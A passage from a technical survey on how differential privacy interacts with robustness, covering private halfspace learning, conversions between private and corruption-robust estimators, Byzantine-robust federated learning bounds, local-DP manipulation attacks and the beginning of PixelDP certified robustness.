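### Other open questions and later results

The lower bound for proper learners also lacks the factor 1/ε that appears in the algorithm's bound. At ε = 0.1 the algorithm needs about ten times as many examples as at ε = 1, while the lower bound stays the same because Steinke and Ullman proved their theorem for ε = 1. They mention that generic reductions supply the right dependence on ε in many cases. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* cites a later bound of order √(d · log(1/δ))/ε for estimating all d frequencies, which is harder than producing a vector merely correlated with them. The later bound therefore doesn't transfer directly, but the missing factor looks more like a technical problem than a sign that fewer examples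 would suffice.

All these theorems measure the adversary's changes by Euclidean distance, whereas much of the experimental work limits the change to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of 10,000 pixels by only 8 of 255 brightness levels moves an image a Euclidean distance of about 3.1. In 2022, Ghazi and colleagues considered an adversary who flips a fraction of an input's ±1 coordinates, and noted that under standard DP the error must still grow with d. For changes limited per pixel, *Privately Learning Decision Lists and a Differentially Private Winnow* (Bun and Fang, 2026) may offer a starting point. It gives a private version of Winnow, a classic algorithm suited to margins of that kind, and the number of mistakes grows only polylogarithmically with the dimension. But this result counts mistakes on examples that arrive one at a time and that no adversary has changed.

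For classes beyond halfspaces, the optimal sample complexity of private learning is uncertain even without robustness, and Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) posed the general question in *Invited Open Problem*. Moran and Yan's near-optimal bound in terms of the Littlestone dimension shows how useful a positive δ can be. Their method builds its candidate classifiers from the data, so removing one record can remove a candidate, and δ covers the probability of outputting such a candidate. For learning a linear subspace, the number of examples this approach needs depends on the dimension of the subspace but not on the dimension of the surrounding space. Nobody has yet shown that a method of this kind can preserve robustness.

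Real data also rarely satisfy the assumption that some halfspace has a margin of γ on every example. Using features from pretrained networks, Wang and colleagues found no margin between two classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, until they removed about 0.1% of the images. Their private learner tolerates such outliers and, unlike DP Batch Perceptron, does not need γ as an input. With 50,000 records, 50 outliers, γ = 0.05 and ε = 1, its error bound is about 2.8%, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the learner relies on random projection, which can remove most of the margin in the original space.

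Assumptions about the distribution can remove the need for extra examples to achieve privacy and robustness together. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) studies inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. One of its efficient private algorithms outputs a halfspace whose error is at most a constant times the best possible error, plus α. It needs about d/α² + d/(αε) examples, and privacy adds the second term. At α = 0.1 and ε = 1, that term is a tenth of the first.

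Racca and colleagues consider only ordinary error, but a short argument extends their guarantee to robust risk when a halfspace through the origin produces all the labels without noise. A Gaussian input has the same probability ρ of lying within distance r of any hyperplane through the origin, and a smaller probability for hyperplanes that miss the origin. At r = 0.1, ρ is about 8%. The true halfspace therefore has robust risk ρ, and any learned halfspace with error α has robust risk at most ρ + α, so an accurate private halfspace is almost as robust as the true one. The added difficulty that Ghazi and colleagues proved can arise only on distributions where an accurate halfspace may have a much smaller margin than the best one.

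## Corrupted training data: when one guarantee produces the other

For halfspaces, combining DP with test-time robustness can take many extra examples. DP is much easier to combine with corruption robustness, where the adversary alters some of the training records but not the test inputs. A private algorithm that rarely fails already tolerates some corrupted records, and a general method turns algorithms that tolerate corruption into private ones. Most of these theorems concern estimation, such as inferring a population's average blood pressure from a sample of patients.

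### Robust statistics as a starting point

*Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) first connected the two properties. Since the 1960s, statisticians have designed "robust" estimates that a few outliers cannot badly distort. Dwork and Lei called them "an excellent starting point" for private estimates.

*Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, an earlier draft by Dwork and Lei (2008), compares the mean with the median. Suppose a clerk enters one of 1,001 blood pressure readings as 120,000 instead of 120. The mean rises by about 120, but the median moves at most to the next higher reading. A standard way to make a number private is to add noise in proportion to how far one record could move it. If readings had no upper limit, the mean would need unlimited noise, while the median seems to need very little.

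Robustness alone doesn't make the median private, though. With 1,001 patients, the median is one patient's exact reading. On some datasets, changing a single record can also move the median a long way, for example from 110 to 150 when 501 readings are 110 and the other 500 are 150. Statisticians exclude such cases by assuming a distribution with many readings near the median, but DP has to hold for every dataset.

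Dwork and Lei's solution was called Propose-Test-Release. For the median, the algorithm divides the number line into short intervals and counts how many records would have to change to move the median out of its current interval. It adds Laplace noise to this count and returns no answer if the noisy count is below about (ln n)². Otherwise it publishes the median with noise scaled to the width of an interval. A median near the edge of its interval can fail the test even on well-behaved data, so after a failure the algorithm repeats the test with the intervals shifted by half their width.

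With a million readings from a normal distribution, and intervals a hundredth of the interquartile range wide, the threshold is about 190 records. For at least one of the two sets of intervals, moving the median out of its interval requires changing more than a thousand records. On the dataset of 110s and 150s, changing one record is enough, so at ε = 1 the algorithm almost always refuses to answer. Very occasionally the noise is large enough that it answers anyway, which is why the guarantee is approximate DP.

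### From privacy to corruption robustness

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, asked when private algorithms are automatically robust. The central calculation takes only a few lines.

Let W be the set of wrong answers, meaning those too far from the truth. Suppose that an ε-DP algorithm A gives an answer in W with probability at most β on the original dataset X. An adversary then changes k records, which produces X′. As in the single-bit example, each of the k steps between neighbours can multiply the probability of W by at most e^ε, so

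Pr[A(X′) ∈ W] ≤ e^(kε) · β.

Take ε = 0.1, k = 50 and β = 10⁻⁶. Then e^5 is about 148, and the algorithm still fails with probability at most about 0.00015. The adversary can inspect the whole dataset before choosing the 50 records and can replace them with anything, because DP covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. The calculation assumes that one trusted party holds all the data, rather than many machines each holding part of it.

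In this literature, neighbouring datasets usually differ in the value of one record. If they instead differ by one added or removed record, each replacement takes two steps, and the bound for 50 replacements rises to e^10 · 10⁻⁶, or about 0.022.

Under approximate DP, each step can also add δ, so the bound becomes e^(kε) · (β + kδ). For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, the failure probability is at most:

| Records changed | Pure DP | Approximate DP, δ = 10⁻⁶ |
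|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 |
| 50 | 0.00015 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.022 | no useful limit |
| 150 | no useful limit | no useful limit |

A hundred records is 1% of a dataset of 10,000. Tolerating 10% corruption by the same argument would mean allowing for 1,000 changes, which multiply the algorithm's failure probability by up to e^100, or about 10^43, so it would need a β of about 10⁻⁴⁵. In general, tolerating a fixed fraction of corrupted records this way requires a failure probability that shrinks exponentially with n.

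Failures are usually made rarer by running an algorithm several times and combining the answers, but each run uses up some of the privacy budget. Georgiev and Hopkins note that optimal private algorithms often achieve very small failure probabilities without repetition. For a d-dimensional Gaussian with known covariance, estimating the mean privately to within α, with failure probability β, requires on the order of (d + ln(1/β))/(αε) examples. Lowering β to e^(−d) only doubles this number. The algorithm then tolerates about d/ε corrupted records out of 2d/(αε), a fraction of α/2. At α = 0.1 that is 5% of the data, ignoring constants and assuming that ε is small enough for the privacy term to determine the sample size.

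The fraction of corrupted examples an algorithm can tolerate depends on whether ln(1/β) is added to d or multiplies it. Georgiev and Hopkins designed two fast private algorithms for estimating a mean with only k nonzero coordinates. One needs about (k² + ln(1/β))/(α²ε) examples, and the other needs about k² · ln(1/β)/(α²ε). By the same calculation, the first can tolerate corruption in a fraction of about α²/2 of its examples, but the second is guaranteed to tolerate only about α²/k². At k = 100, the second fraction is 5,000 times smaller.

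The implication also means that if a task needs many examples when some of the data are corrupt, a pure-DP algorithm with a small enough failure probability needs many too, because it would also solve the corrupted version. One such task is deciding whether d normally distributed measurements are independent with variance 1, or clearly not. Without privacy or corruption, on the order of d examples are enough. With any constant fraction of corrupted records, the task needs on the order of d². Highly reliable private algorithms therefore also need on the order of d² examples, which for 1,000 measurements means a million instead of a thousand, ignoring constants. This is the opposite of a separation between privacy and robustness, since a private algorithm that reliable is already robust to corruption and needs no additional examples to become so.

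Georgiev and Hopkins used the same approach to find a computational barrier in classification. A parity function labels a list of ±1 values by multiplying together the values at certain hidden positions. A slow pure-DP algorithm can learn such functions from about (d + ln(1/β))/(εα) examples, while the known fast algorithm needs about d · ln(1/β)/(εα). They proved that no fast private algorithm can match the slow one at every failure probability β unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. The proof uses the fact that learning parities from corrupted labels is NP-hard.

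### From corruption robustness to privacy

The opposite direction takes more work. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, independently found the same general method. It starts from a robust estimator and gives each candidate answer t a score:

score(X, t) = the smallest number of records in X that must change before the estimator returns t, or something very close to it.

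The method then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score/2). Changing one record changes each score by at most 1, so the method is an instance of the exponential mechanism and satisfies pure DP on every dataset. It is accurate because the estimator is robust. If altering a fraction τ of the data cannot move the estimator more than α from the truth, every answer more than α from the truth has a score above τn and an exponentially small weight.

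Suppose that 1,000 readings come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. Use the median as the robust estimator, with ε = 0.1. To move the median from its current value to t, an adversary has to change about as many records as there are readings between the two. Ignoring sampling fluctuations, this gives:

| Distance of the answer from the median | Records that must change | Weight relative to the median |
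|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 79 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 191 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 341 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Beyond all the readings | 500 | 10⁻¹¹ |

On average, the private answer lies about 0.05 from the median, which itself misses the true mean by about 0.03.

The same method fails with the sample mean. If readings can be any number, changing one record can give the mean any value. Every wrong answer then has a score of 1, and its weight is about 95% of the right answer's. The output is still private, but it is little better than a random number from the permitted range.

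Even with the median, the permitted range must be finite, because far-away answers have tiny weights but there may be very many of them. If the range extends 1,000 units in each direction, the answers beyond all the readings have a combined probability of about 3 in 10 million. If it extends four billion units, the output is one of these meaningless answers about half the time.

Asi and colleagues give a general condition for an estimate made up of d numbers. Suppose that the answer lies within a distance R of zero and that the method treats answers within α₀ of each other as close. The robust estimator must stay within α of the truth when an adversary alters a fraction

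τ = 2(d · ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)) / (nε)

of the records. If it does, and α₀ is at most α, the private answer is within 4α of the truth with probability at least 1 − 2β. For a single number with R = 1,000, α₀ = 0.1, β = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the estimator has to tolerate about 276 altered records. That is 2.8% of a dataset of 10,000.

Hopkins and colleagues turn a similar condition into a sample size. To estimate the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 to within about α, it is enough to have on the order of

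1/α² + (1 + ln(1/β))/(αε) + ln R/ε

examples. The first term is the ordinary cost of sampling, and the other two come from privacy. At α = ε = 0.1, β = 0.01 and R = 1,000, the terms are about 100, 560 and 70, ignoring constants. In d dimensions, the 1 in each numerator becomes d and the last term becomes d · ln R/ε. Hopkins and colleagues note that the bound is tight up to constants.

For one-dimensional problems with a bounded answer, Asi and colleagues proved that the two guarantees are nearly equivalent. Under mild conditions, the smallest error any ε-DP algorithm can achieve is within a constant factor of the smallest error achievable when an adversary corrupts a fraction of about ln n/(nε) of the data. At n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 90 records. The two errors are defined with different failure probabilities, but both probabilities shrink as a power of n. Earlier general conversions,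 including Propose-Test-Release, gave errors larger by a factor of about 1/ε.

In d dimensions, the argument leaves a gap of about a factor of d, and the best robust estimator may not lead to the best private one. For example, when estimating every coordinate of a Gaussian mean to within α, the general analysis gives a term of order d/(αε). Hopkins and colleagues reduced it to d^(2/3)/(αε^(2/3)) + √d/(αε) by analyzing one robust estimator more closely. With a million coordinates and ε = 1, the term falls from 1,000,000/α to 11,000/α.

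### When the conversion is fast

Computing a score for the median only requires counting readings, but for a general estimator it requires searching through every possible way of altering the dataset, which is infeasible for large n. Hopkins and colleagues showed that the conversion can often run in polynomial time if the set of possible answers is convex and the robust estimator uses the Sum-of-Squares method. This method replaces a hard search with a sequence of convex optimisation problems.

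They used this to learn a d-dimensional Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance. Under approximate DP, their polynomial-time algorithm needs about d²/α² + d²/(αε) + ln(1/δ)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms that were both private and robust needed at least on the order of d^3.5 examples. For d = 100, d^3.5 is 10 million, while d² is 10,000.

The same algorithm tolerates a small fraction η of corrupted records, which add an error of roughly η. Its sample size is close to the minimum for privacy alone, and the error from corruption is close to the best possible without privacy. For this problem, combining the two guarantees therefore adds almost nothing to the sample size or error that each requires separately.

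In March 2026, *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* extended the conversion to Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior belief about the unknown quantity. Suppose each reading has a standard deviation of 1 and the prior for the mean is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The best estimate is then exactly half the sample mean. A private algorithm that approximates this estimate must therefore approximate the sample mean, not the population mean.

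The conversion still works when the target is the sample mean, even though one extreme reading can change that mean drastically. The robust estimator only has to recover the mean that the sample had *before* the adversary altered it. This gives a polynomial-time private algorithm whose error approaches the best possible. The paper proves a similar result for linear regression.

For a d-dimensional mean, a slow private algorithm adds an error of about d/(εn), and the fast one adds a further d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) n^(3/4)). With d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and ε = 1, these are about 0.01 and 0.03, compared with an unavoidable error of about 0.07. The paper also gives evidence that fast algorithms cannot avoid the second term if their failure probability must be exponentially small in d. It uses a standard but unproved heuristic to argue that the corrupted-data version is hard for fast algorithms, then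 applies Georgiev and Hopkins's implication.

### Where the two guarantees come apart

*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (Kothari, Manurangsi and Velingker, 2021) gives two reasons why robustness does not automatically imply privacy. First, privacy is a worst-case guarantee, whereas robustness makes sense only under assumptions about the distribution of the data. Second, privacy has to protect ordinary records as well as outliers. The plain median fails to be private for both reasons. It jumps on the dataset of 110s and 150s, and it publishes one patient's reading even on well-behaved data.

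The score-based conversion avoids both problems under pure DP. Its privacy proof requires only that changing one record changes each score by at most 1, and the assumptions about the distribution matter only for accuracy. Approximate DP can handle an infinite range of possible answers by discarding every answer whose score is too high, but privacy then depends on how the estimator behaves on atypical datasets. Hopkins and colleagues therefore require a stronger estimator that, on any dataset, either rejects the data or gives a stable answer. Asi and colleagues instead test privately whether the dataset is far from any on which the estimator is unstable, much as Dwork and Lei did.

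Whether privacy implies robustness at all can depend on whether the DP is pure or approximate. In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) studied algorithms that learn a whole probability distribution from samples. They measured error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

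They proved that every class of distributions that is learnable under pure DP is also robustly learnable. A pure-DP learner can exist only if, at each level of accuracy, finitely many distributions approximate the whole class, which follows from a packing argument like the one for halfspaces. A learner can choose the best of these finitely many candidates even when some of the data are corrupt. Its error is at most three times the distance between the corrupted distribution and the class, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The choice can also satisfy pure DP, so a single algorithm can have both guarantees.

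Under approximate DP, the implication fails. In the counterexample, each distribution has three parts, for instance:

- 90% of the probability is on one point that the whole class shares.
- 9.9% is spread evenly over a finite set of points, which can be of any size.
- 0.1% is on a "name tag", a single point that no other distribution in the class uses.

No finite number of samples is enough to learn the spread-out part directly, but anyone who sees the name tag knows the whole distribution. A sample of 50,000 contains the tag about 50 times. The noisy counts described earlier for halfspaces reveal it privately, since 50 is well above their threshold of about 14 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The class also contains distributions whose second and third parts are much smaller, but for any given accuracy, one sample size works for all of them.

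An adversary can ruin this by deleting the name tags, which removes only 0.1% of the probability. However many samples the learner has, some distribution in the class will then give it an error of at least 1.2%, or 12 times the corrupted fraction, with probability at least 1/7. In other parts of the class, the tag is even smaller relative to the spread-out part, and the ratio of error to corrupted fraction grows without limit, so no constant multiple of the corrupted fraction can bound the error.

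Georgiev and Hopkins's calculation does not rule this out, because with a positive δ it covers at most about ln(1/δ)/ε changed records. That limit is 14 here, and the adversary deletes about 50. Under pure DP, the learner could not use the tags, because the class contains infinitely many distributions that are a fixed distance apart.

An adversary who can only *add* records does much less damage. Ben-David and colleagues proved that any learnable class stays learnable against such an adversary, up to an error proportional to the corrupted fraction. Their learner tries every subset of one part of the sample, knowing that at least one subset is clean, and uses the rest of the data to choose among the results. This learner isn't private, and they left open whether an approximate-DP learner could do the same.

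The counterexample shows that approximate DP does not imply corruption robustness. It does not show that the two conflict, because once the name tags are gone, no algorithm can learn the class, private or not.

### Why altered test inputs are a different problem

In titles such as *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, "robustness" means robustness to changes in the training data. These theorems don't answer the question about adversarial examples, because the same altered test image can fool two nearly identical models.

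The private halfspace learner based on random projection is an example. By Georgiev and Hopkins's calculation, its pure-DP version keeps its low classification error when an adversary changes up to about ln(1/β)/ε training records, even though projection can remove most of the learner's margin.

A learner can also be robust at test time but not to corrupted training data. One example is a learner that puts its threshold a distance γ below the smallest positive example. If the true threshold is 0.5 and γ is 0.01, one false record that labels 0.1 as positive moves the learned threshold to 0.09, and the classifier then mislabels every negative example above that.

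Using the conversion to get test-time robustness does not avoid the extra samples that Ghazi and colleagues proved necessary for learning halfspaces privately and robustly under pure DP. Suppose that, on some data, a corruption-robust estimator can recover a halfspace's ideal weight vector w\* to within a small fraction of γ. The converted algorithm would then return a private vector close to w\*, and that vector would keep most of the margin. Because the vector has d coordinates, the sample bound of Hopkins and colleagues is at least of order d/ε, and Ghazi and colleagues' lower bound grows at the same rate.

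## Distributed learning: when privacy weakens protection against malicious participants

When one trusted party holds all the data, combining privacy with robustness to corrupted data can carry almost no extra penalty. Often there is no such party. In federated learning, hospitals that cannot share scans, or phone owners who don't want to share what they type, keep their data and send a server only the updates it needs to train a shared model. If they don't trust the server either, each has to add privacy noise to its updates before sending them, and the noise makes false updates harder to spot. Like the results for centrally held data, the theorems about this conflict concern corrupted contributions to training, not perturbed test inputs.

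### How noise hides malicious machines

A machine is *Byzantine* if it may send anything, because it is faulty or an attacker controls it. Byzantine machines can coordinate, and the server doesn't know which ones they are. The usual defence is to combine the messages using a robust estimator, such as the median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging.

Suppose 10,000 clinics each send a server the average blood pressure of their patients, and the honest averages lie around 120 with a standard deviation of 1. If 1,000 malicious clinics send 140, the server can detect and discard those values. To avoid detection, the malicious clinics would have to send something like 122, which moves the overall average by only 0.2.

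Now suppose every honest clinic adds noise with a standard deviation of 20. Honest messages routinely fall between 80 and 160, so the malicious clinics can report 140 without standing out and move the average by 2. The noise nearly cancels, leaving an error of about 0.2. More clinics would reduce that error further, but the shift of 2 would remain as long as a tenth of the clinics were malicious. A trusted server avoids this because it can discard outliers first and then add noise once, to the result.

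### A lower bound with three terms

In 2021, Guerraoui and colleagues conjectured that combining privacy with Byzantine robustness was impractical because the batch size would have to grow with the number of model parameters. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023), Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues objected that this analysis relied on an unnecessarily strict definition of robustness, and set out to find exactly how much accuracy is lost by combining the two.

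In this model, n machines hold m records each, and up to f of the machines are malicious, where f < n/2. The server follows the protocol but may try to learn about the records. An algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-*distributed DP* if, for every honest machine, the full transcript of its communication with the server is (ε, δ)-DP with respect to that machine's records. Neighbouring datasets here differ in the value of one record.

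An algorithm is (f, ϱ)-*robust* if its output θ̂ satisfies

E[L_H(θ̂)] − min L_H ≤ ϱ,

where L_H is the average loss on the honest machines' data. This must hold whichever n − f machines are honest. A further quantity, G, measures how much the honest machines differ. The squared distance between one machine's gradient and the honest average is at most G², averaged over the honest machines.

The lower bound concerns a simple task, estimating the mean of d-dimensional records with squared distance as the loss. For n ≥ 3 and G ≥ 1, the theorem states that every algorithm with both properties has

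ϱ = Ω̃( d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G² ),

where Ω̃ means "at least on the order of", ignoring logarithmic factors. It assumes that ε ≤ 1/(4√(2n ln(m + 1))), that ϱ ≤ (f + 1)/(100(n − f)), and that 2^(−m^(1−a)) ≤ nδ ≤ 1/(8m^(1+a)) for some a between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the last is the cost of robustness alone. Allouah and colleagues attribute the middle term to the two requirements together.

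Suppose 100 hospitals, 10 of them malicious, hold 1,000 records each, with d = 100, G = 1 and ε = 0.005. Ignoring constants and logarithms, privacy alone contributes 0.04, robustness alone 0.1, and the joint term 0.004. Halving ε raises the privacy term to 0.16 and the joint term to 0.016. The joint term is always f/d times the privacy term, so it is smaller whenever the model has more parameters (d) than there are malicious machines (f).

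### How the proof works, and a gap in it

The privacy term comes from reducing the problem to one where all the data is held in one place. If all n machines have the same dataset, the distributed algorithm becomes a central private algorithm that queries this dataset n times. Steinke and Ullman's lower bound for estimating averages privately then applies.

For the robustness term, suppose n − f machines report the value x and f report −x. If the machines reporting −x are malicious, the right answer is x. If instead f of the machines reporting x are malicious, the right answer is the honest average, x(n − 3f)/(n − f), which is 0.78x for the 100 hospitals. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so in at least one of them its error must be at least half the difference between the two right answers.

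The argument for the joint term combines both ideas. One machine holds an arbitrary private dataset of values ±1 with average b, f machines hold only −1, and the rest hold only +1. The server again cannot tell which of two possible sets of machines is the honest one. Allouah and colleagues argue that an output with low error for both sets must also estimate b well, and Steinke and Ullman's bound limits how accurate that estimate can be.

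This step doesn't establish a separate joint cost. The inequality derived from the two cases is

E[(θ̂ − b)²] ≤ 4 + ϱ(n − f)/(f + 1).

But b lies between −1 and 1, and rounding θ̂ to the nearest point in that range can only improve it, so the left side never needs to exceed 4. The inequality therefore holds even for an output that ignores the private dataset. Also, when G ≥ 1, no algorithm can meet the theorem's conditions if even one machine is malicious. The robustness argument alone shows that ϱ must be at least f/(16(n − 2f)), but the theorem covers only algorithms with ϱ ≤ (f + 1)/(100(n − f)), and the first bound is larger whenever f ≥ 1. For the 100 hospitals, the two bounds are 0.0078 and 0.0012.

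The separate arguments for privacy alone and robustness alone are unaffected. The joint term is also still meaningful as an upper bound, because Allouah and colleagues designed an algorithm whose error has the same three terms, with an extra factor of log(1/δ) on the first. This error bound holds for smooth, strongly convex losses with bounded gradients, when the share of malicious machines is below half by a fixed margin. Each honest machine clips its gradients, adds Gaussian noise, and sends a running average of the results. The server combines the messages using a rule called SMEA. Among all groups of n − f messages, it picks the one that varies least in its most variable direction and averages the messages in that group.

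Looking at one direction at a time matters because noise with variance σ² per coordinate has total variance dσ². A rule that measures messages by their total spread, as the standard analysis of medians and trimmed means does, gives attackers d times as much room. In the hospital example, that would raise the joint term from 0.004 to 0.4, making it the largest of the three. But SMEA must examine about 17 trillion groups when n = 100 and f = 10, and its original experiments used only a logistic regression with 69 parameters and 7 machines.

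### Local DP and manipulation attacks

Privacy has been rigorously proved to weaken protection against malicious participants in *local* DP, where each person randomises their own record before sending it. Google and Apple have both deployed such systems. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) studthe protocols in which each person sends a single message, and compares attackers who lie about their data with attackers who ignore the randomisation and send whatever they like.

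The simplest protocol is randomised response. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = 0.1, people tell the truth only 52.5% of the time, so the server has to magnify the small surplus of yes answers by

(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) ≈ 20

to estimate the true surplus. It magnifies malicious answers by the same factor. Suppose that half of a million people would truthfully answer yes, and that 10,000 of the million are malicious:

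| What happens | Typical error in the estimated share of yes answers |
|---|---|
| Everyone is honest, with local DP | 1 percentage point |
| The 10,000 all claim to be a yes, without privacy | 0.5 points |
| The 10,000 all send "yes", with local DP | 10 points |

Cheu and colleagues proved that no other protocol of this type avoids the problem. Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and let f of the n people be malicious, with n ≥ 931 and f ≤ n/8. For every such protocol under pure local DP, there is a case, either with no attack or under attack, in which its estimate of the mean is wrong by at least

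((e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)) · ( f/(2n) + √(ln 6/(2n)) )

with probability at least 1/78. For the million people, that is an error of 0.12 in the mean, or 6 percentage points in the share of yes answers.

The proof compares two populations. If 60% of people have yes as their true answer and nobody is malicious, about 50.5% of the messages are yes. If 50% have yes as their true answer and the 10,000 attackers all send yes, about 50.5% of the messages are again yes. The server receives nearly the same messages in both cases, so it can't give the right answer in both. Cleverer randomisation doesn't help, because earlier work had shown that the output of any pure-DP randomiser for one bit can be produced by processing the output of randomised response. The attack also works under approximate DP if δ is much smaller than 1/n.

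Here, requiring both privacy and robustness does cause more error than requiring either alone. Privacy alone causes an error of about 1/(ε√n), and malicious participants alone cause about f/n, but the combination causes about f/(εn). For small ε and large n, the combined error can exceed both separate errors by any factor. Adding participants doesn't reduce it if the malicious share stays the same. The extra error depends on strong privacy, though, since the magnification factor falls from 20 at ε = 0.1 to about 2.2 at ε = 1 and almost exactly 1 at ε = 10.

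The attack gets stronger as the number of possible values each person can report grows. If each person reports one word from a dictionary of d words, attackers can distort the estimated word frequencies by about (√d/ε) · f/n, up to a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 words and ε = 0.1, roughly one malicious user in a thousand could make the estimate worthless, ignoring constants and logarithms.

All of this depends on attackers controlling the messages they send. If secure hardware or cryptography forces every device to randomise correctly, attackers can only lie about their data, and the magnification disappears. Allouah and colleagues cite a 2022 result that local DP and robustness do not interfere when the data is corrupted before it is randomised.

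### Do deployed systems show the conflict?

In the position paper *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) argue that no system can be robust, private and efficient at once under worst-case assumptions about attackers. They describe an experiment in which poisoning 10% of the hospitals in a joint project reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to below chance. In another, two compromised phones were enough to make a keyboard model suggest the attacker's chosen words 94% of the time. They say the privacy noise hid the malicious updates in both cases.

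These cases show that federated systems are easy to attack, but they don't isolate the damage caused by the noise, which would require running the same attack on the same system without DP. The position paper also cites an experiment by Naseri and colleagues in which DP noise blocked some hidden triggers of this kind and left others intact. The position paper's main theoretical evidence is the three-term lower bound, including the joint term. Even if that term were proved, the resulting error would depend on ε and the share of malicious participants, and would be tolerable for some values.

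The paper's practical advice is more convincing. Many systems don't face an attacker as powerful as the theorems assume, and assuming a weaker one can greatly reduce the loss of protection that privacy causes.

### Reducing the cost by trusting someone

One such assumption is that every pair of machines shares a secret random seed. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) uses this assumption in an algorithm called CafCor. In each round, each pair generates a random vector from its seed, which one machine adds to its message and the other subtracts from its own. The server receives only heavily disguised messages, but most of the noise cancels when it combines them. Malicious machines can prevent some of the cancellation, so the error grows with f. CafCor also replaces SMEA with a polynomial-time filter, which repeatedly finds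 the direction in which the messages vary most and gives less weight to the messages that contribute most to that variation.

The stronger assumption of a trusted server nearly eliminates the extra error from requiring privacy and robustness together. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) proved a lower bound for this setting in which malicious machines multiply the privacy term by 1 + f/n, which is below 1.5 because f is less than n/2. The paper's algorithm matches the bound for strongly convex losses up to constants and a factor that measures how unevenly the loss curves, at least when a fixed share of the machines is malicious.

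Both papers protect a machine's whole dataset instead of one record. When d is at least n, the part of the error that depends on privacy compares as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Trust assumption | Error that depends on privacy | Relative size for n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (local DP) | d/(nε²) | 100 |
| Secret seeds shared between machines | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 11 |
| Trusted server | (1 + f/n)d/(n²ε²) | 1.1 |

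A trusted server still has to choose its aggregation rule carefully, because the noise must cover the largest change that one honest machine can cause in the combined result. For a plain average of n bounded messages, that change shrinks as 1/n, but for many robust rules it doesn't. Xiang and colleagues showed that it also shrinks as 1/n for a trimmed mean that drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate. In their tests on image classification, with 250 malicious machines out of 1,000, this rule was consistently the most accurate under DP.

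In experiments, CafCor also came close to the accuracy of training with a trusted server. With 5 malicious machines out of 100, it reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. Ordinary training with a trusted server and no attackers did equally well, while training under local DP reached only about 30%. But ε was about 28 on MNIST and 40 on Fashion-MNIST, so the formal privacy guarantee was very weak.

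Cryptography can replace the trusted server. *Giskard* (2026) describes a system in which the parties combine their updates through secure multi-party computation, which hides the individual updates, and add noise only to the combined result. The test used handwritten characters and 11,850 parties, 24% of them malicious. Under one strong attack at ε = 100, the system kept 63.1% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for local DP with CafCor's filter and 10% for local DP with a median. Under a weaker attack, it beat both local methods by about 56 points at ε = 10 but by only 3 points at ε = 100, where there is less noise. This fits the explanation that noise on individual messages hides the attackers.

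The theory is less complete for neural networks. Most of these convergence proofs assume that gradients are bounded, which fails even for simple quadratic losses. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, removed that assumption and proved error bounds for non-convex losses, which neural networks have. The bounds discussed so far are for error on the training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) examines the gap between training error and error on new data, which stronger privacy can widen or narrow. For non-convex losses, even with a trusted server, the upper bound of Xiang and colleagues doesn't match their lower bound, so it is still unknown exactly how much combining the two guarantees increases the error.

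## What private training does to a neural network's robustness

No theorem shows that DP and test-time robustness conflict in neural networks, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with DP-SGD. Private training made networks easier to fool in some experiments, but in others private networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones. Before these experiments, researchers had used the mathematics of DP to make networks provably robust by applying it to the pixels of an input instead of the records in a training set.

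### Treating pixels as records

The DP inequality limits how much the distribution of a random output can change when the input changes slightly. The input is usually a set of people's records, but Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) applied the inequality to a single image in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Each time the network classifies an image, their method, PixelDP, adds random noise to the image or to the output of an early layer. Two images within a distance L of each other take the place of neighbouring datasets.

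Write κ and λ for the two parameters of this guarantee, to keep them apart from ε and δ, which concern training records. Let A_k(x) be the score between 0 and 1 that the network gives to label k on one noisy run. For every image x′ within L of x and every threshold t,

Pr[A_k(x) > t] ≤ e^κ · Pr[A_k(x′) > t] + λ.

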